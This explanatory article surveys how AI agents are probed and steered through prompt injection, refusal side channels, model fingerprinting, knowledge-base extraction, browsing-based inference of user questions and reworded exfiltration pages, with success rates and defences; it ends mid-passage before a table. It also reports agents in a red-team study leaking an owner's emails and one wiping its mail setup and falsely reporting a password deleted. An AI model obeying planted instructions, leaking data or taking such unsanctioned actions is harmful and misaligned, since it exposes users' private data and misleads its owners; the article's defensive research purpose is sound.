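# How AI agents can be probed, steered and made to leak data without a software exploit

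## What an AI agent exposes to outsiders

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that is connected to tools, data and permissions and chooses its own steps towards a task. The model alone only produces text, by predicting what comes next in a given passage. Ordinary software tools, such as a database search, a web browser or a mail program, turn some of that text into actions. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort email, write code and search the web, and this work requires access to records and accounts that the company keeps from outsiders.

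An outsider who wants those records has traditionally had to steal a password or find a flaw in the software that holds them. With an agent, someone who can talk to it, or write something it will later read, may be able to get it to hand over data or take an action it has permission to take, even if none of the code involved has a bug in the usual sense. An agent that breaks into other systems on its own is a different problem, which *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats as offensive capability. A model with malicious behaviour trained into its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is also a separate problem, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes as model poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

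### The loop

In a hypothetical example, a company that sells home routers puts an agent on its help desk, with tools to fetch the next ticket from the support queue, search the customer records, and send email from the support address. A ticket is whatever someone typed into the contact form on the company's website, which anyone can fill in. The agent works through the queue at night with no employee watching.

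Say a customer writes that her router has not arrived. The program that runs the agent, which is ordinary code with no model in it, first assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. This context contains the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the ticket. The program sends it to the model, which returns a tool call, a structured request to run a function. In this case the request is for a customer search using her email address. The program runs the search, adds her record to the end of the context and sends the whole context to the model again. The model then returns a tool call to email her the tracking number. The program sends the email, adds a confirmation to the context and calls the model once more. This time the model returns a closing note and no tool call, and the loop ends.

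The companies that sell the models describe the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own"; it outputs a request, and other software carries it out. The help-desk agent closely resembles the examples in OpenAI's *Function calling*, which describes the exchange in five steps and includes among its example tools one that looks up a given user's account details and one that issues refunds for lost orders.

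The software around the model therefore holds the permissions. The router company's program logs in to the customer database with credentials that open any record, because any customer might write in. When a tool call arrives, the program can check its format (OpenAI has a strict mode for this). But unless a developer has added another check, nothing in the loop establishes whose words led to the call.

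The text an agent reads has several authors. The company wrote the instructions, a developer wrote the tool descriptions, and a stranger wrote the ticket. Even the record from the company's own database may contain outside text, such as a delivery note that a customer typed in months ago.

### Two ways to reach an agent

In NIST's taxonomy, an attacker with *query access* can submit messages to the model, and an attacker with *resource control* can alter documents, web pages or other material that the model takes in while it runs. An agent open to either is reachable. If the router company also put its agent behind a chat window, any visitor to the site would have query access. Anyone who files a ticket for the nightly queue has resource control over a small piece of what the agent reads, and so does the owner of any web page the agent might open.

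An attacker who works through a chat window is the agent's user, but an attacker with resource control may never open the application. The user is then someone else, who may only have asked for a summary of their email, and NIST notes that in many cases this user is the victim.

Both kinds of reach allow probing, which means sending inputs or watching actions to learn what an agent knows, can do and will refuse. Both also allow steering, which means changing what the agent does through the content it reads. Outsiders usually do this with black-box access, so they can see the agent's inputs and outward behaviour but not its model, prompts or logs. For the help desk, that behaviour is mostly the replies sent to the attacker's own inbox.

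### One channel for instructions and data

This matters mainly because a model can't reliably tell the company's instructions from a stranger's text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that everything in the context "eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a model works on. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, with no separate categories for data and instructions.

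Developers try to restore the distinction between instructions and data by labelling outside text and by training models to give the system prompt more weight than anything in a retrieved document. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed. David C regards them as added on top of a technology that does not make the distinction itself, and thinks the problem may never go away completely. This is an engineer's judgement rather than a proof, but NIST also says that current mitigations do not offer full protection, and that application designers may therefore want to assume an attack is possible whenever a model is exposed to untrusted input.

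Better labels would still leave another problem, because the help desk exists to act on requests in tickets. When a customer asks for her invoice to be sent to a new email address, her message is both data and an instruction, and the company wants the agent to deal with it. An agent that ignored every request in a ticket would be safe but useless. The company needs an agent that carries out the requests the writer is entitled to make, and the ticket's text alone doesn't show which those are.

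Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction although its author has no authority to instruct it. Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with an older attack on databases. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the agent, and it overrides instructions that should take priority, such as the system prompt. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its vendor has forbidden. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor, although it puts their own and their users' data at risk.

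Indirect prompt injection places an attacker's instructions in content that the agent retrieves, such as an email, a ticket or a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and the name. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and gave it tools to read and send email, search an address book and keep notes. In one test, an incoming email contained instructions that led the assistant to read the address book and forward the email to the contacts in it, where other assistants could read it. In another, the assistant saved part of the planted text in its notes. It behaved normally after a reset, but acted on the planted text again when the user asked it to check its notes.

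The researchers also tested Bing Chat, a live Microsoft product whose internal workings they could not see. Hidden text on a web page was enough to make the chatbot try to get the user's real name and put it in a link. Prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them got through when they came from a web page. All of these tests were demonstrations, and the mock assistant used prepared content rather than a real mailbox. They show that the attack can work, but not how often it would.

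Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, have since searched 1.2 billion web addresses, along with results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,300 instances of planted instructions, some aimed at customer-support agents. About 70 per cent were in parts of a page that browsers never display. In 5,200 trials of such pages on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8 per cent, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to roughly 1 per cent or less when the page's structure was kept. Because 54 templates account for 95 per cent of the instances, these results are reassuring about stock text but are much weaker evidence about text tailored to a particular agent.

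NIST also calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take harmful actions. At the router company, an instruction hidden in a ticket is indirect injection because the agent fetches the ticket from a queue, whereas the same instruction typed into a chat window would be direct injection.

### Classic exploits and confused deputies

In a classic software exploit, an attacker sends input that triggers a defect in a program's code and makes the program do something its programmers never intended. The standard example is SQL injection, which prompt injection is named after. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a careless programmer inserts whatever a visitor types into a search box directly into a query, the visitor can use characters with a special meaning in SQL to end the intended query early and add his own commands, which the database runs. Another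 example is the buffer overflow, a memory error in which a program copies input into a space too small to hold it. The surplus spills into neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can use this to make the processor execute what he sent.

Both defects can be fixed at the source. Once someone finds and corrects the faulty line, the attack stops working. A parameterised query sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text cannot be run as a command, whatever it contains. For memory errors, David C cites memory tagging in ARM processors as the equivalent, where the hardware marks what each region is for and enforces the marks.

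The help-desk agent may have no faulty line of code. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a similar case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's source code for the machine, permission to write to files in the system directory where it was stored, so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same system directory, and one day a user gave the compiler the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

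Hardy then looked for the component at fault and could not find one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong later, when the staff granted the licence. A rule against naming files in the system directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, while a rule protecting the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy's explanation was that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. The term "confused deputy" now means a program that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

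An AI agent is in the same position as the compiler. The writer of a ticket has no right to open another customer's record, but the agent does. If the ticket gets the agent to look up that record and email it, the search tool returns the requested record, the mail tool delivers the message, and the program connecting them passes on two well-formed requests. The model follows an instruction in its context, as it was trained to do. Whether it is working correctly is debatable, and Willison calls such attacks exploits, but there is no flaw equivalent to the unescaped search box. Chu attributes the harm to the combination of authorised actions. Looking up a record and sending an email are each allowed, but doing one and then the other for the wrong person leaks data. Threat models for ordinary software, which set out what needs protecting, from whom and through which entry points, have to be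 extended to cover such combinations.

Hardy's remedy only partly carries over to language models. He wanted programs to hold *capabilities*, each of which both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler, and the compiler's author could have specified which capability to use for each output. Nobody can specify that for a language model, because its next tool call depends on the whole context at once. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that designers can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. The code around the model can still apply part of Hardy's idea. OpenAI's guide already advises developers to have their code supply an order number it already has instead of leaving the model to fill it in. The guide recommends this to reduce the model's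 work, but it also prevents a stranger's text from changing that argument.

### Three conditions for data theft

An agent can be as easy to confuse as any other and still have no private data to leak, or no way to leak it. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content (text or images that an attacker could control), and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. Moving data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

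The help-desk agent meets all three in its normal work, because the customer records are private, anyone can submit a ticket, and the email tool can reach any address. Suppose a ticket opens with an ordinary complaint but later includes a passage, written to look like a note from the company's staff, that asks for another customer's details. If the model follows the passage, the loop runs as it did for the woman with the missing router, with a search, a record added to the context, and an email. The log would list the same two tools in the same order.

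A designer can block the theft by removing any one condition, but at a help desk each removal causes problems. The agent cannot answer most questions without the records, and it has no work without the tickets. Limiting the email tool to replies would stop a ticket from directing data to a third address, but an attacker who filed the ticket could still receive data in the reply. For this agent, it is better to restrict the customer search so that a ticket can lead only to its own author's record, which requires the company to establish who the author is.

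Willison points out that besides email, an agent can leak data through any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image or shows the user a link to click. In the few weeks before he wrote, researchers had reported attacks of this type on Microsoft 365 Copilot (known as EchoLeak), GitLab's Duo chatbot and GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents. The GitHub server met all three conditions by itself because it could read issues that anyone can file on a public project, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private contents. Willison adds that vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases he has collected, usually by blocking the route by which data left. Those fixes left the model as open to injected instructions as before, as one would expect if nobody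 knows how to fix the channel that instructions and data share.

The trifecta covers only data theft. NIST also lists injections that make a system give false summaries, withhold sources or stop using one of its tools. Those attacks need neither private data nor a way to send data out, and neither does a fraudulent refund. If the router company cut off its agent's access to customer records and gave it the refund tool OpenAI uses as an example, a stranger could no longer use a ticket to get customers' addresses, but might still be able to get the company's money.

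## Learning what an agent holds from its answers and its browsing

The thefts described so far depend on an agent obeying someone who has no right to instruct it. An outsider can also learn a good deal from an agent that behaves properly, by sending it ordinary requests and recording its responses. How much the outsider learns depends mostly on how much each response reveals and how many responses they can collect before anyone notices.

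### How much an answer can reveal

Information theory measures what an answer reveals in bits. A reliable answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most one bit, which is enough to cut a list of equally likely possibilities in half. Someone looking for one item in a list of about a million can ask whether it is in the first half, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on. Twenty questions are enough, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The questions have to be well chosen, though. If the asker is already 99 per cent sure the answer will be no, hearing it gives only 0.08 bits on average.

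Agents do not answer this reliably. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested web-browsing agents that signalled yes by requesting a page and no by not requesting it, and 6.2 per cent of the bits were wrong. At that rate, the chance of getting twenty correct answers is only 28 per cent, and one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the list. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of success to 80 per cent, but takes sixty questions.

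Cleverer schemes do better, up to a limit. If a fraction p of the answers are wrong, each answer gives at most 1 − H(p) bits of information, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For p = 0.062 this is 0.66 bits, so finding one item in a million reliably takes at least 30 questions or so. The same researchers measured an error rate of 26 per cent for a signal based on timing. At that rate, a yes-or-no answer gives at most 0.17 bits, and the search needs well over a hundred questions. These calculations also assume that errors are independent. A model that misreads a question may well misread it the same way next time, and repeating the question would then help less than calculated.

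### Refusals as answers

A refusal can also reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) considers an agent that can read files and send email. An attacker plants text that tells the agent to open the file where a Linux machine keeps its users' encrypted passwords. A policy check outside the model blocks the call, so nothing from the file enters the agent's context. But if the error is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the context now shows that the file exists, and the planted text can have the agent report this in a short email. A filter that scans outgoing mail for secrets finds nothing, because the email contains no text from any file.

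One fact like this reveals little, but an attacker can repeat the attempt over a list of files or services. Each allowed or denied outcome reveals up to one bit, and Chinaei points out that the series can map what the system protects. The analysis doesn't cover users who attack an agent directly. If a chat agent repeats its error messages to users, they could presumably build the same map without planting any text.

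Chinaei's proposed defence records every blocked call and treats the agent's next call as if the refusal had influenced it. In a run of the password-file attack on a Python prototype, the defence stopped the email, which a simpler data-tracking system had let through. This was one scenario, built to show the difference between the two systems, so it doesn't measure how often real agents leak data this way. The rule will also block harmless calls that follow a refusal, as Chinaei concedes, because code outside the model can't tell whether the refusal affected the next call.

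More simply, an operator can check the log for a run of denials, which a sweep through forbidden files leaves behind and which is unusual in most kinds of work. The operator can also return the same error for missing and forbidden files. This would remove the clue in the password example, although an attacker could still tell allowed calls from denied ones.

### Identifying the model behind an agent

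Failed tool calls can also reveal which model an agent runs on, which many companies don't disclose. This helps an attacker because jailbreaks transfer only partly from one model to another, and an attacker who knows the model can test jailbreaks on their own copy first.

Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, had agents copy awkward strings exactly into a tool's argument, including one with an invisible Unicode character. Models differ in how they split text into tokens, and a model that splits such a string in an odd place is more likely to produce malformed output. The tool rejects this output, and the agent sees the error and tries again. The first failure helps to tell model families apart, but it can't separate two models that split text identically. Accuracy for those pairs was 50 per cent, the same as chance.

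The two Llama 3 models repaired the string differently. The smaller one often cut it short and failed again, while the larger one more often encoded the troublesome character properly. By also using the order of repairs, Zhao and colleagues named the right model 93 per cent of the time for the Llama pair. Over all six candidate models, accuracy was 65.2 per cent with one probe, 92.8 per cent with ten and 96.0 per cent with fifty, even though the substitute models had instructions to claim that they were GPT-4o. Naming one of six models takes only 2.6 bits of information, so ten probes is a lot for so little information.

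Zhao and colleagues present this as a way for customers to check whether a vendor has secretly swapped in another model. Their auditor can see the tool arguments and error messages, which someone writing to a help desk usually can't. The probes would also stand out, since customers rarely ask an agent to reproduce a meaningless identifier character by character. The researchers ran all the tests on their own software with fairly old models, and they expect that stripping invisible characters from tool arguments would weaken the signal.

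Ordinary conversation may work just as well. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a classifier on writing style and word choice. After a few turns of normal chat, it identified which of six base models an agent used with 98 per cent accuracy. They also trained a model to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, including agents it had never seen. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a matching pair above a non-matching one (0.5 is guessing), rose from 0.77 with a single pair of conversations to 0.94 with fifty conversations per agent.

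White and colleagues also tested the method on conversations with the public assistants of five airlines. With the airlines' names removed, the AUC was 0.93. The chats were designed to be ordinary, so an airline would have had little reason to notice them. The method links conversations to a common source, but it doesn't recover the hidden instructions.

### Copying a knowledge base through an agent

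Companies often give an agent reference material that they wouldn't publish, such as a clinic's guidelines or a broker's research reports. Customers can ask about the material but can't download it. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of such a collection an attacker could copy using only the agent's final answers. The attacker has black-box access and knows roughly what the target tool is for, which the company's advertising might reveal.

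This is harder than searching a database directly, for two reasons. First, the model selects which tool to call, and it might send a medical question to a search of treatment guidelines when the attacker wants records of past consultations. Second, even when it selects the right tool, it rewrites the request as a short search query. It may reduce a detailed description of symptoms to "headache", so many different requests return the same few records.

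The researchers' method, ToolSiphon, gets the agent to choose the target tool by wording requests around what distinguishes it from its rivals. It breaks the tool's public description into short phrases and gives each a score m = α − β, where α is the phrase's similarity in meaning to the whole description and β is its highest similarity to any phrase describing a rival tool. A phrase that would suit a rival equally well scores low, and the five highest-scoring phrases guide the wording of the requests. If the attacker doesn't know what other tools the agent has, ToolSiphon generates plausible ones for the comparison.

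ToolSiphon gets its search terms by collecting names, identifiers and values from each reply, and it puts them unchanged into later requests. The model is more likely to keep a specific term, such as the name of a rare disease, than a long description. The search then returns records close to that term, which supply more terms for the next round.

Most of the tests used an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash with ten tools, two of which resembled the target. Each target tool held 200 records from one of six public datasets, and ToolSiphon could make 200 requests. On average it recovered 74.3 per cent of the records when it had descriptions of the other tools and 66.3 per cent when it did not. A record counted as recovered if a judging model found that the copy matched it and kept its core information, so not all the copies are word for word. The best earlier method, which the researchers adapted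 for agents, reached 47.0 per cent and gained little after the first 50 to 70 requests. ToolSiphon also worked when the researchers switched the agent to GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek V4 Flash.

One request per record is generous. When Zang and colleagues enlarged the collection but kept to 200 requests, recovery held steady up to 500 records, then fell as the collection grew to 1,000, because each reply can hold only a limited amount. A company's real collection may be far larger, and copying most of it would take a long series of requests.

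Some of this leakage comes with normal use. On the health dataset, 200 expert-level medical questions from a public test set recovered 41 per cent of the records, and 1,000 recovered 53 per cent. ToolSiphon recovered 82 per cent with 200 requests. It is much better at reaching records that earlier answers missed, and it is hard to block because it gets them the way any user would.

The defences reduced extraction but did not stop it. A filter for words such as "copy" and "repeat" lowered recovery on the health dataset from 82 to 77 per cent, and telling the agent in its system prompt to refuse extraction attempts lowered it to 58 per cent. A second model that judged the intent of each request also helped, as did a filter that compared replies with the source text, but both check one message at a time, and the intent shows only over the whole series.

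Adding two decoy tools with the same function but different records cut the health figure to 25 per cent, because the attacker could no longer target one source. But an attacker who wants to build a rival service might be content to copy all three.

Access control in the tool itself set a much firmer limit. Zang and colleagues divided the records among three membership levels and had the software behind the tool check the user's account before each search. ToolSiphon recovered nothing above the attacker's level, though it still got about 69 per cent of the records available at that level. The router company's customer search has no such check, because its credentials give access to every record. Missing checks seem to be common. The researchers inspected the code of 735 official plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents, and found no check on individual records or users in 560 of them,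 though the services behind those plugins may have their own checks.

Most single requests would look normal to an operator. In one of the paper's examples, a patient describes symptoms and asks about similar cases. Another example asks outright for source-level evidence, which a reviewer might notice. It should be easier to spot two hundred requests from one account that work steadily across a subject and reuse terms from earlier replies, but only if someone reviews whole accounts and can tolerate false alarms about honest heavy users.

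ToolSiphon also worked on three commercial platforms: Dify, Coze and OpenAI's GPTs. The researchers attacked private agents that they had built on these platforms and filled with test data. They did not test any company's working agent, where usage limits or monitoring might have cut the attack short.

### Inferring a user's question from the pages an agent opens

ToolSiphon works only on agents that will answer the attacker. Many agents answer only their own user but browse the web for them, and a website's operator can see which of its pages an agent opens. Liang and colleagues built the SNOOP system to find out how much an agent's page choices reveal about its user.

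The attacker runs a website and has planted a link to it, labelled as further references, on another page that the agent visits. The attacker doesn't know the user's question and can't see the agent's traffic to other sites. On the attacker's site, the agent finds a short menu of references and opens the one that suits its task. In the paper's example, a user has asked why flu can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The agent chooses "biological mechanisms" over "clinical outcomes", then "immune response" over "pathogenesis". From these two page requests, the attacker learns which part of the question the agent is working on.

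Neither request contains private data, but the agent's choice of page is enough to carry information out. That makes Willison's third condition for data theft, a way to communicate externally, very easy to meet. Alibaba Cloud has put questions to visiting agents in words, but a site doesn't have to do that to get information from them.

Liang and colleagues compared six signals a site could read. In each test, the agent's task matched one of four subjects, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

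| What the site observes | Trials that gave a signal | Subject identified when there was a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Which link the agent opens | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Whether it opens an optional page | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| How many requests it makes | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| The order in which it opens pages | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| How much of a file it downloads | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| How long it waits | 87.3% | 58.6% |

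The agent's choice of link was the most accurate signal, and with four links it carries up to two bits in a single request, so SNOOP relies on menus. A longer menu could carry more, but accuracy fell from 93.8 per cent with four options to 50 per cent with sixteen, and to 13 per cent when the sixteen overlapped in meaning. Two menus of four can also separate sixteen subjects, and if each choice is right 93.8 per cent of the time, both will be right 88 per cent of the time. It is therefore better to start with broad subjects and let each choice determine the next menu, which makes the probing adaptive.

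Going in stages helps, but it doesn't remove the noise. After four levels of detail, the staged approach found the right subject 49 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for a single menu. Four independent choices, each 93.8 per cent accurate, would have found it 77 per cent of the time, so the later choices must have been less reliable, perhaps because narrow subjects are harder to tell apart.

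The site also has to keep track between visits, because an agent splits its user's request into parts, leaves for other sites and may come back while working on a different part. For each part, SNOOP stores the subjects it has offered and the choices it has seen, so the next visit continues from there instead of starting again from the broadest subjects. If the agent ignores a menu, SNOOP repeats it, then offers a broader one, and then moves to another part of the task. At the end, a language model infers the user's likely question from the choices, and over several conversations it builds a profile of the user.

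Liang and colleagues ran SNOOP on the agents Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research, each with three underlying models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash). The tasks were 500 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and 378 conversation turns from a research dataset with 26 user personas. SNOOP obtained a readable series of choices for 94 per cent of the questions and 83 per cent of the conversation turns, with about six menus for each.

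The researchers scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true items found. The average was 0.89 for the concepts in a Stack Exchange question and 0.80 for facts about a persona, such as location or employment. When they replaced the choices made by Codex on GPT-5.5 with random ones, the score for concepts fell from 0.81 to 0.10, so the information came from the agent's choices and not from guesses by the model that wrote up the results.

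The 0.89 is somewhat inflated because it leaves out questions for which SNOOP got no readable choices, whereas the 0.81 for Codex counts those as zero. The scoring also gives half marks for a concept somewhat broader or narrower than the true one. Results for individual personas ranged from zero to above 0.9, and household subjects in the conversations scored only 0.44.

The way the link was planted is a bigger limitation. The agents browsed a stored copy of the web, and the researchers put their link on 2,600 pages that the agents had opened early in preliminary runs of the tasks. A real attacker would have to control a page that the right agent happens to visit, and the 94 per cent figure doesn't measure how often that would happen. Codex is a commercial product, but the experiment used public questions and a research dataset, not its users' private information.

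Someone checking the agent's log would see half a dozen visits to one unfamiliar site, which is normal for a research task. The agent took longer, used more tokens and gave slightly less complete answers, but a user would have no normal run to compare with. Four published defences against prompt injection lowered SNOOP's scores by at most 0.03, since they look for planted instructions, actions unrelated to the task or private data being sent out. When the researchers instead planted instructions to send a secret out directly, the attack succeeded in only 0.38 per cent of trials.

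Their remedy has the agent's software download everything a page links to and let the model choose among the local copies, so that the site receives the same requests whatever the user asked. If the agent needs another page, the software fetches it in a shuffled batch with unrelated ones. This lowered the scores for Stack Exchange concepts and for persona facts to 0.39, because SNOOP could no longer distinguish the relevant pages from the others it saw. The agents used at most 30 per cent more tokens but fetched more than four times as many pages.

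## Finding an input that works by repeated attempts

Liang and colleagues planted instructions that told browsing agents to send out a secret, and the attack succeeded in only 0.38 per cent of trials. That figure is for a single try with a prepared text. An attacker who fails can usually try again, so the chance that at least one of several attempts works matters more.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 0.38 per cent, a hundred attempts would give a 32 per cent chance of at least one success, and a thousand would give 98 per cent.

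As with repeated questions, though, attempts on the same model are rarely independent. An attacker who resends a failed text will usually succeed less often than the formula predicts, but one who switches to something different can succeed more often.

### One attack in five wordings

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how far an attack's success depends on its wording. Their agent holds a secret and has to summarise a web page written by an attacker, who controls nothing else. Its instructions forbid it to show the secret to the user or send it anywhere except to one trusted server. In its single step, the agent either posts data to a web address or finishes with a reply.

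No real data could leak, because the secret was a made-up string and the posting tool only recorded what the model tried to send. A trial counted as a success for the attacker only if the agent kept the secret after reading a clean page and tried to send it after reading the planted one.

The six models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI and small versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral that anyone can download. All six came out in 2024 or earlier, so their leak rates are a poor guide to current models. The first round used ten familiar kinds of injection, such as direct orders, text hidden in the page's code and claims of urgency. GPT-4o leaked the secret in none of 200 trials, GPT-4o mini in 10 per cent and Llama in 19.5 per cent.

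Rahman and Kim then kept the goal of the attack but changed how the page described it. They wrote seven new versions that presented the secret as something the task required, such as a checksum or a configuration value, or gave the attacker's server a name that resembled the trusted one. They tried each version 20 times on GPT-4o. Two worked every time, two never worked, and the other three worked in 10, 40 and 70 per cent of trials. New versions also raised the success rate sharply on four of the other five models, though the most effective version varied by model. For example, the configuration-value version always worked on GPT-4o but never on GPT-4o mini.

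Each of those rates comes from one page with one wording. To see how much the wording mattered, the researchers rewrote the checksum page in five ways and ran each version ten times on GPT-4o, which never leaked data when the page contained a plain request. The success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the five versions, with a mean of 52 per cent. The researchers calculated that an attacker who tried three of the five wordings would succeed about 96 per cent of the time.

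The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − 0.52)³, gives a lower figure of 89 per cent. The difference arises because the attacker tries three different wordings and never repeats one. Success rates of 100, 100, 60, 0 and 0 per cent for the five wordings fit all the published figures. There are ten ways to choose three of these wordings, and nine include at least one that always works. The tenth combines the 60 per cent wording with the two that never work, and it fails 40 per cent of the time. The overall chance of failure is a tenth of that, or 4 per cent.

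The 89 per cent figure applies to an attacker who picks a wording at random each time and might pick the same useless one twice. An attacker who crosses off each failed wording does better, because the untried wordings are on average more likely to work than the one that just failed. After one failure, the chance that the next attempt works rises from 52 to 62.5 per cent. An attacker who picks one wording at random and uses it three times does much worse, succeeding only 59 per cent of the time, because two of the five wordings never work.

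The 96 per cent holds only for these five wordings. They are so few, and their success rates vary so widely, that the true mean for this kind of page could easily be 20 points higher or lower. This page was also one of the two strongest attacks. When Rahman and Kim rewrote the other, the configuration-value page, in five ways, one version worked in 70 per cent of trials and the rest never did, so trying three different wordings would succeed only 42 per cent of the time.

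The calculation also assumes that the attacker starts with a working page, which is a big advantage. Rahman and Kim wrote thirteen new pages around other pretexts, and none worked in 130 trials. When they kept the checksum page and changed only the label on the secret and the reason for including it, the page worked in 25 per cent of trials across four neutral labels. Attackers therefore have reason to share a working page, since others can adapt it with little effort.

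### Why a disguised request succeeds

Rahman and Kim used an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, to check whether the disguised pages worked by getting the model to ignore its confidentiality rule. They deleted the rule and ran GPT-4o again. The ten plain attacks still never worked, and the disguised ones worked in 38.1 per cent of trials, compared with 31.9 per cent with the rule in place. This gap may be chance, since two runs of an identical set-up had differed by 8 points.

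The researchers conclude that the model fails to distinguish instructions from data. It treats the planted sentence as part of the task of summarising the page and follows it, much as Greshake and colleagues described in 2023.

However, the attack failed in all 20 trials when the checksum page called the secret a credential instead. The ablation is good evidence that the written rule had little effect, so the model's caution about that word presumably comes from its training, which deleting the rule doesn't change. The ablation therefore can't rule out that the disguise also works by avoiding words the model has learned to be careful about.

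Live agents have behaved similarly in conversation. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging. They invited twenty AI researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, but the testers could also talk to it directly for as long as they liked.

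One agent managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted invented personal details. When someone other than its owner asked for the Social Security number in an email, the agent refused. When asked for the whole email, it disclosed all of it, including the number, a bank account and medical details. As with the checksum page, the agent withheld the information only when the request named it as sensitive.

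Another agent disclosed its owner's emails under pressure. A tester rejected each of the agent's suggestions for solving a problem, accused it of breaching his privacy and said time was running out. He then asked for a list of recent emails, and the agent sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines. When he asked for the contents, it sent nine messages unrelated to him.

A tester emailed the same agent a made-up password and then asked it to delete the message, which it had no tool to do. When she kept pressing, it wiped its local email configuration, cut off its access to the account and reported that the password was gone. The agent's owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to reinstall the mail software.

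These testers kept trying within a single conversation, where each message becomes part of the context for the next, so their attempts were far from independent. A success rate can't be calculated from these episodes. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often. They also report failed attempts, including a request for help with forging emails.

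The study had no control group, such as human assistants or more tightly restricted agents given the same requests. It therefore can't separate the effect of the models from the effects of the generous permissions and of OpenClaw, which was at an early stage and often malfunctioned.

### Defences against fixed and adaptive attacks

Rahman and Kim also tested defences against their disguised pages, and three defences reduced the attacker's success to zero. In the first, the software around the agent blocked data sent to any server not on a list of permitted destinations. That zero follows from the definition of a successful attack, and the list would also block legitimate traffic to servers not on it.

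The second defence split the agent into two parts. One planned the tool call without seeing the page, and the other read the page without having access to the secret. None of 80 disguised attacks worked, and the agent still produced a usable summary in nine of ten runs without an attack.

The third was a longer confidentiality rule, which told the model not to sign, encode, log, append or transmit the secret "in any form". It stopped all 120 attacks, but it is hard to rely on because the attack success rate rose to 48.8 per cent when the researchers removed the words "in any form".

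SecAlign, a published method that trains a model to ignore instructions in outside text, still allowed 32.5 per cent of the disguised attacks. Another defence, which put the page in its own input channel, allowed 38.8 per cent. A filter that searched outgoing data for the secret, including several encoded forms of it, missed the secret every time it was encoded with a simple letter-substitution cipher.

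The finished ChatGPT product did better than the GPT-4o model that Rahman and Kim had tested through OpenAI's programming interface. Its replies didn't reveal a made-up secret in any of the 48 valid trials with four of their pages. They checked only the replies for the secret, and they couldn't tell which part of the product was responsible for the better result.

SecAlign stopped the standard injection its designers had in mind but failed when the attack changed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness on a much larger scale. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. In the original tests, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero, but those tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose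 attack software that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. In their main method, a language model writes several texts, the software tries them on the protected agent, and a second model scores each result from 1 to 10. The first model then receives some past attempts with their scores and proposes improvements. The search could make up to 800 tries on each test case. The cases came from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an attacker tries to make the agent do something the user never asked for.

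The table gives the share of test cases in which each attack succeeded. For GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack scored 0 per cent in every row.

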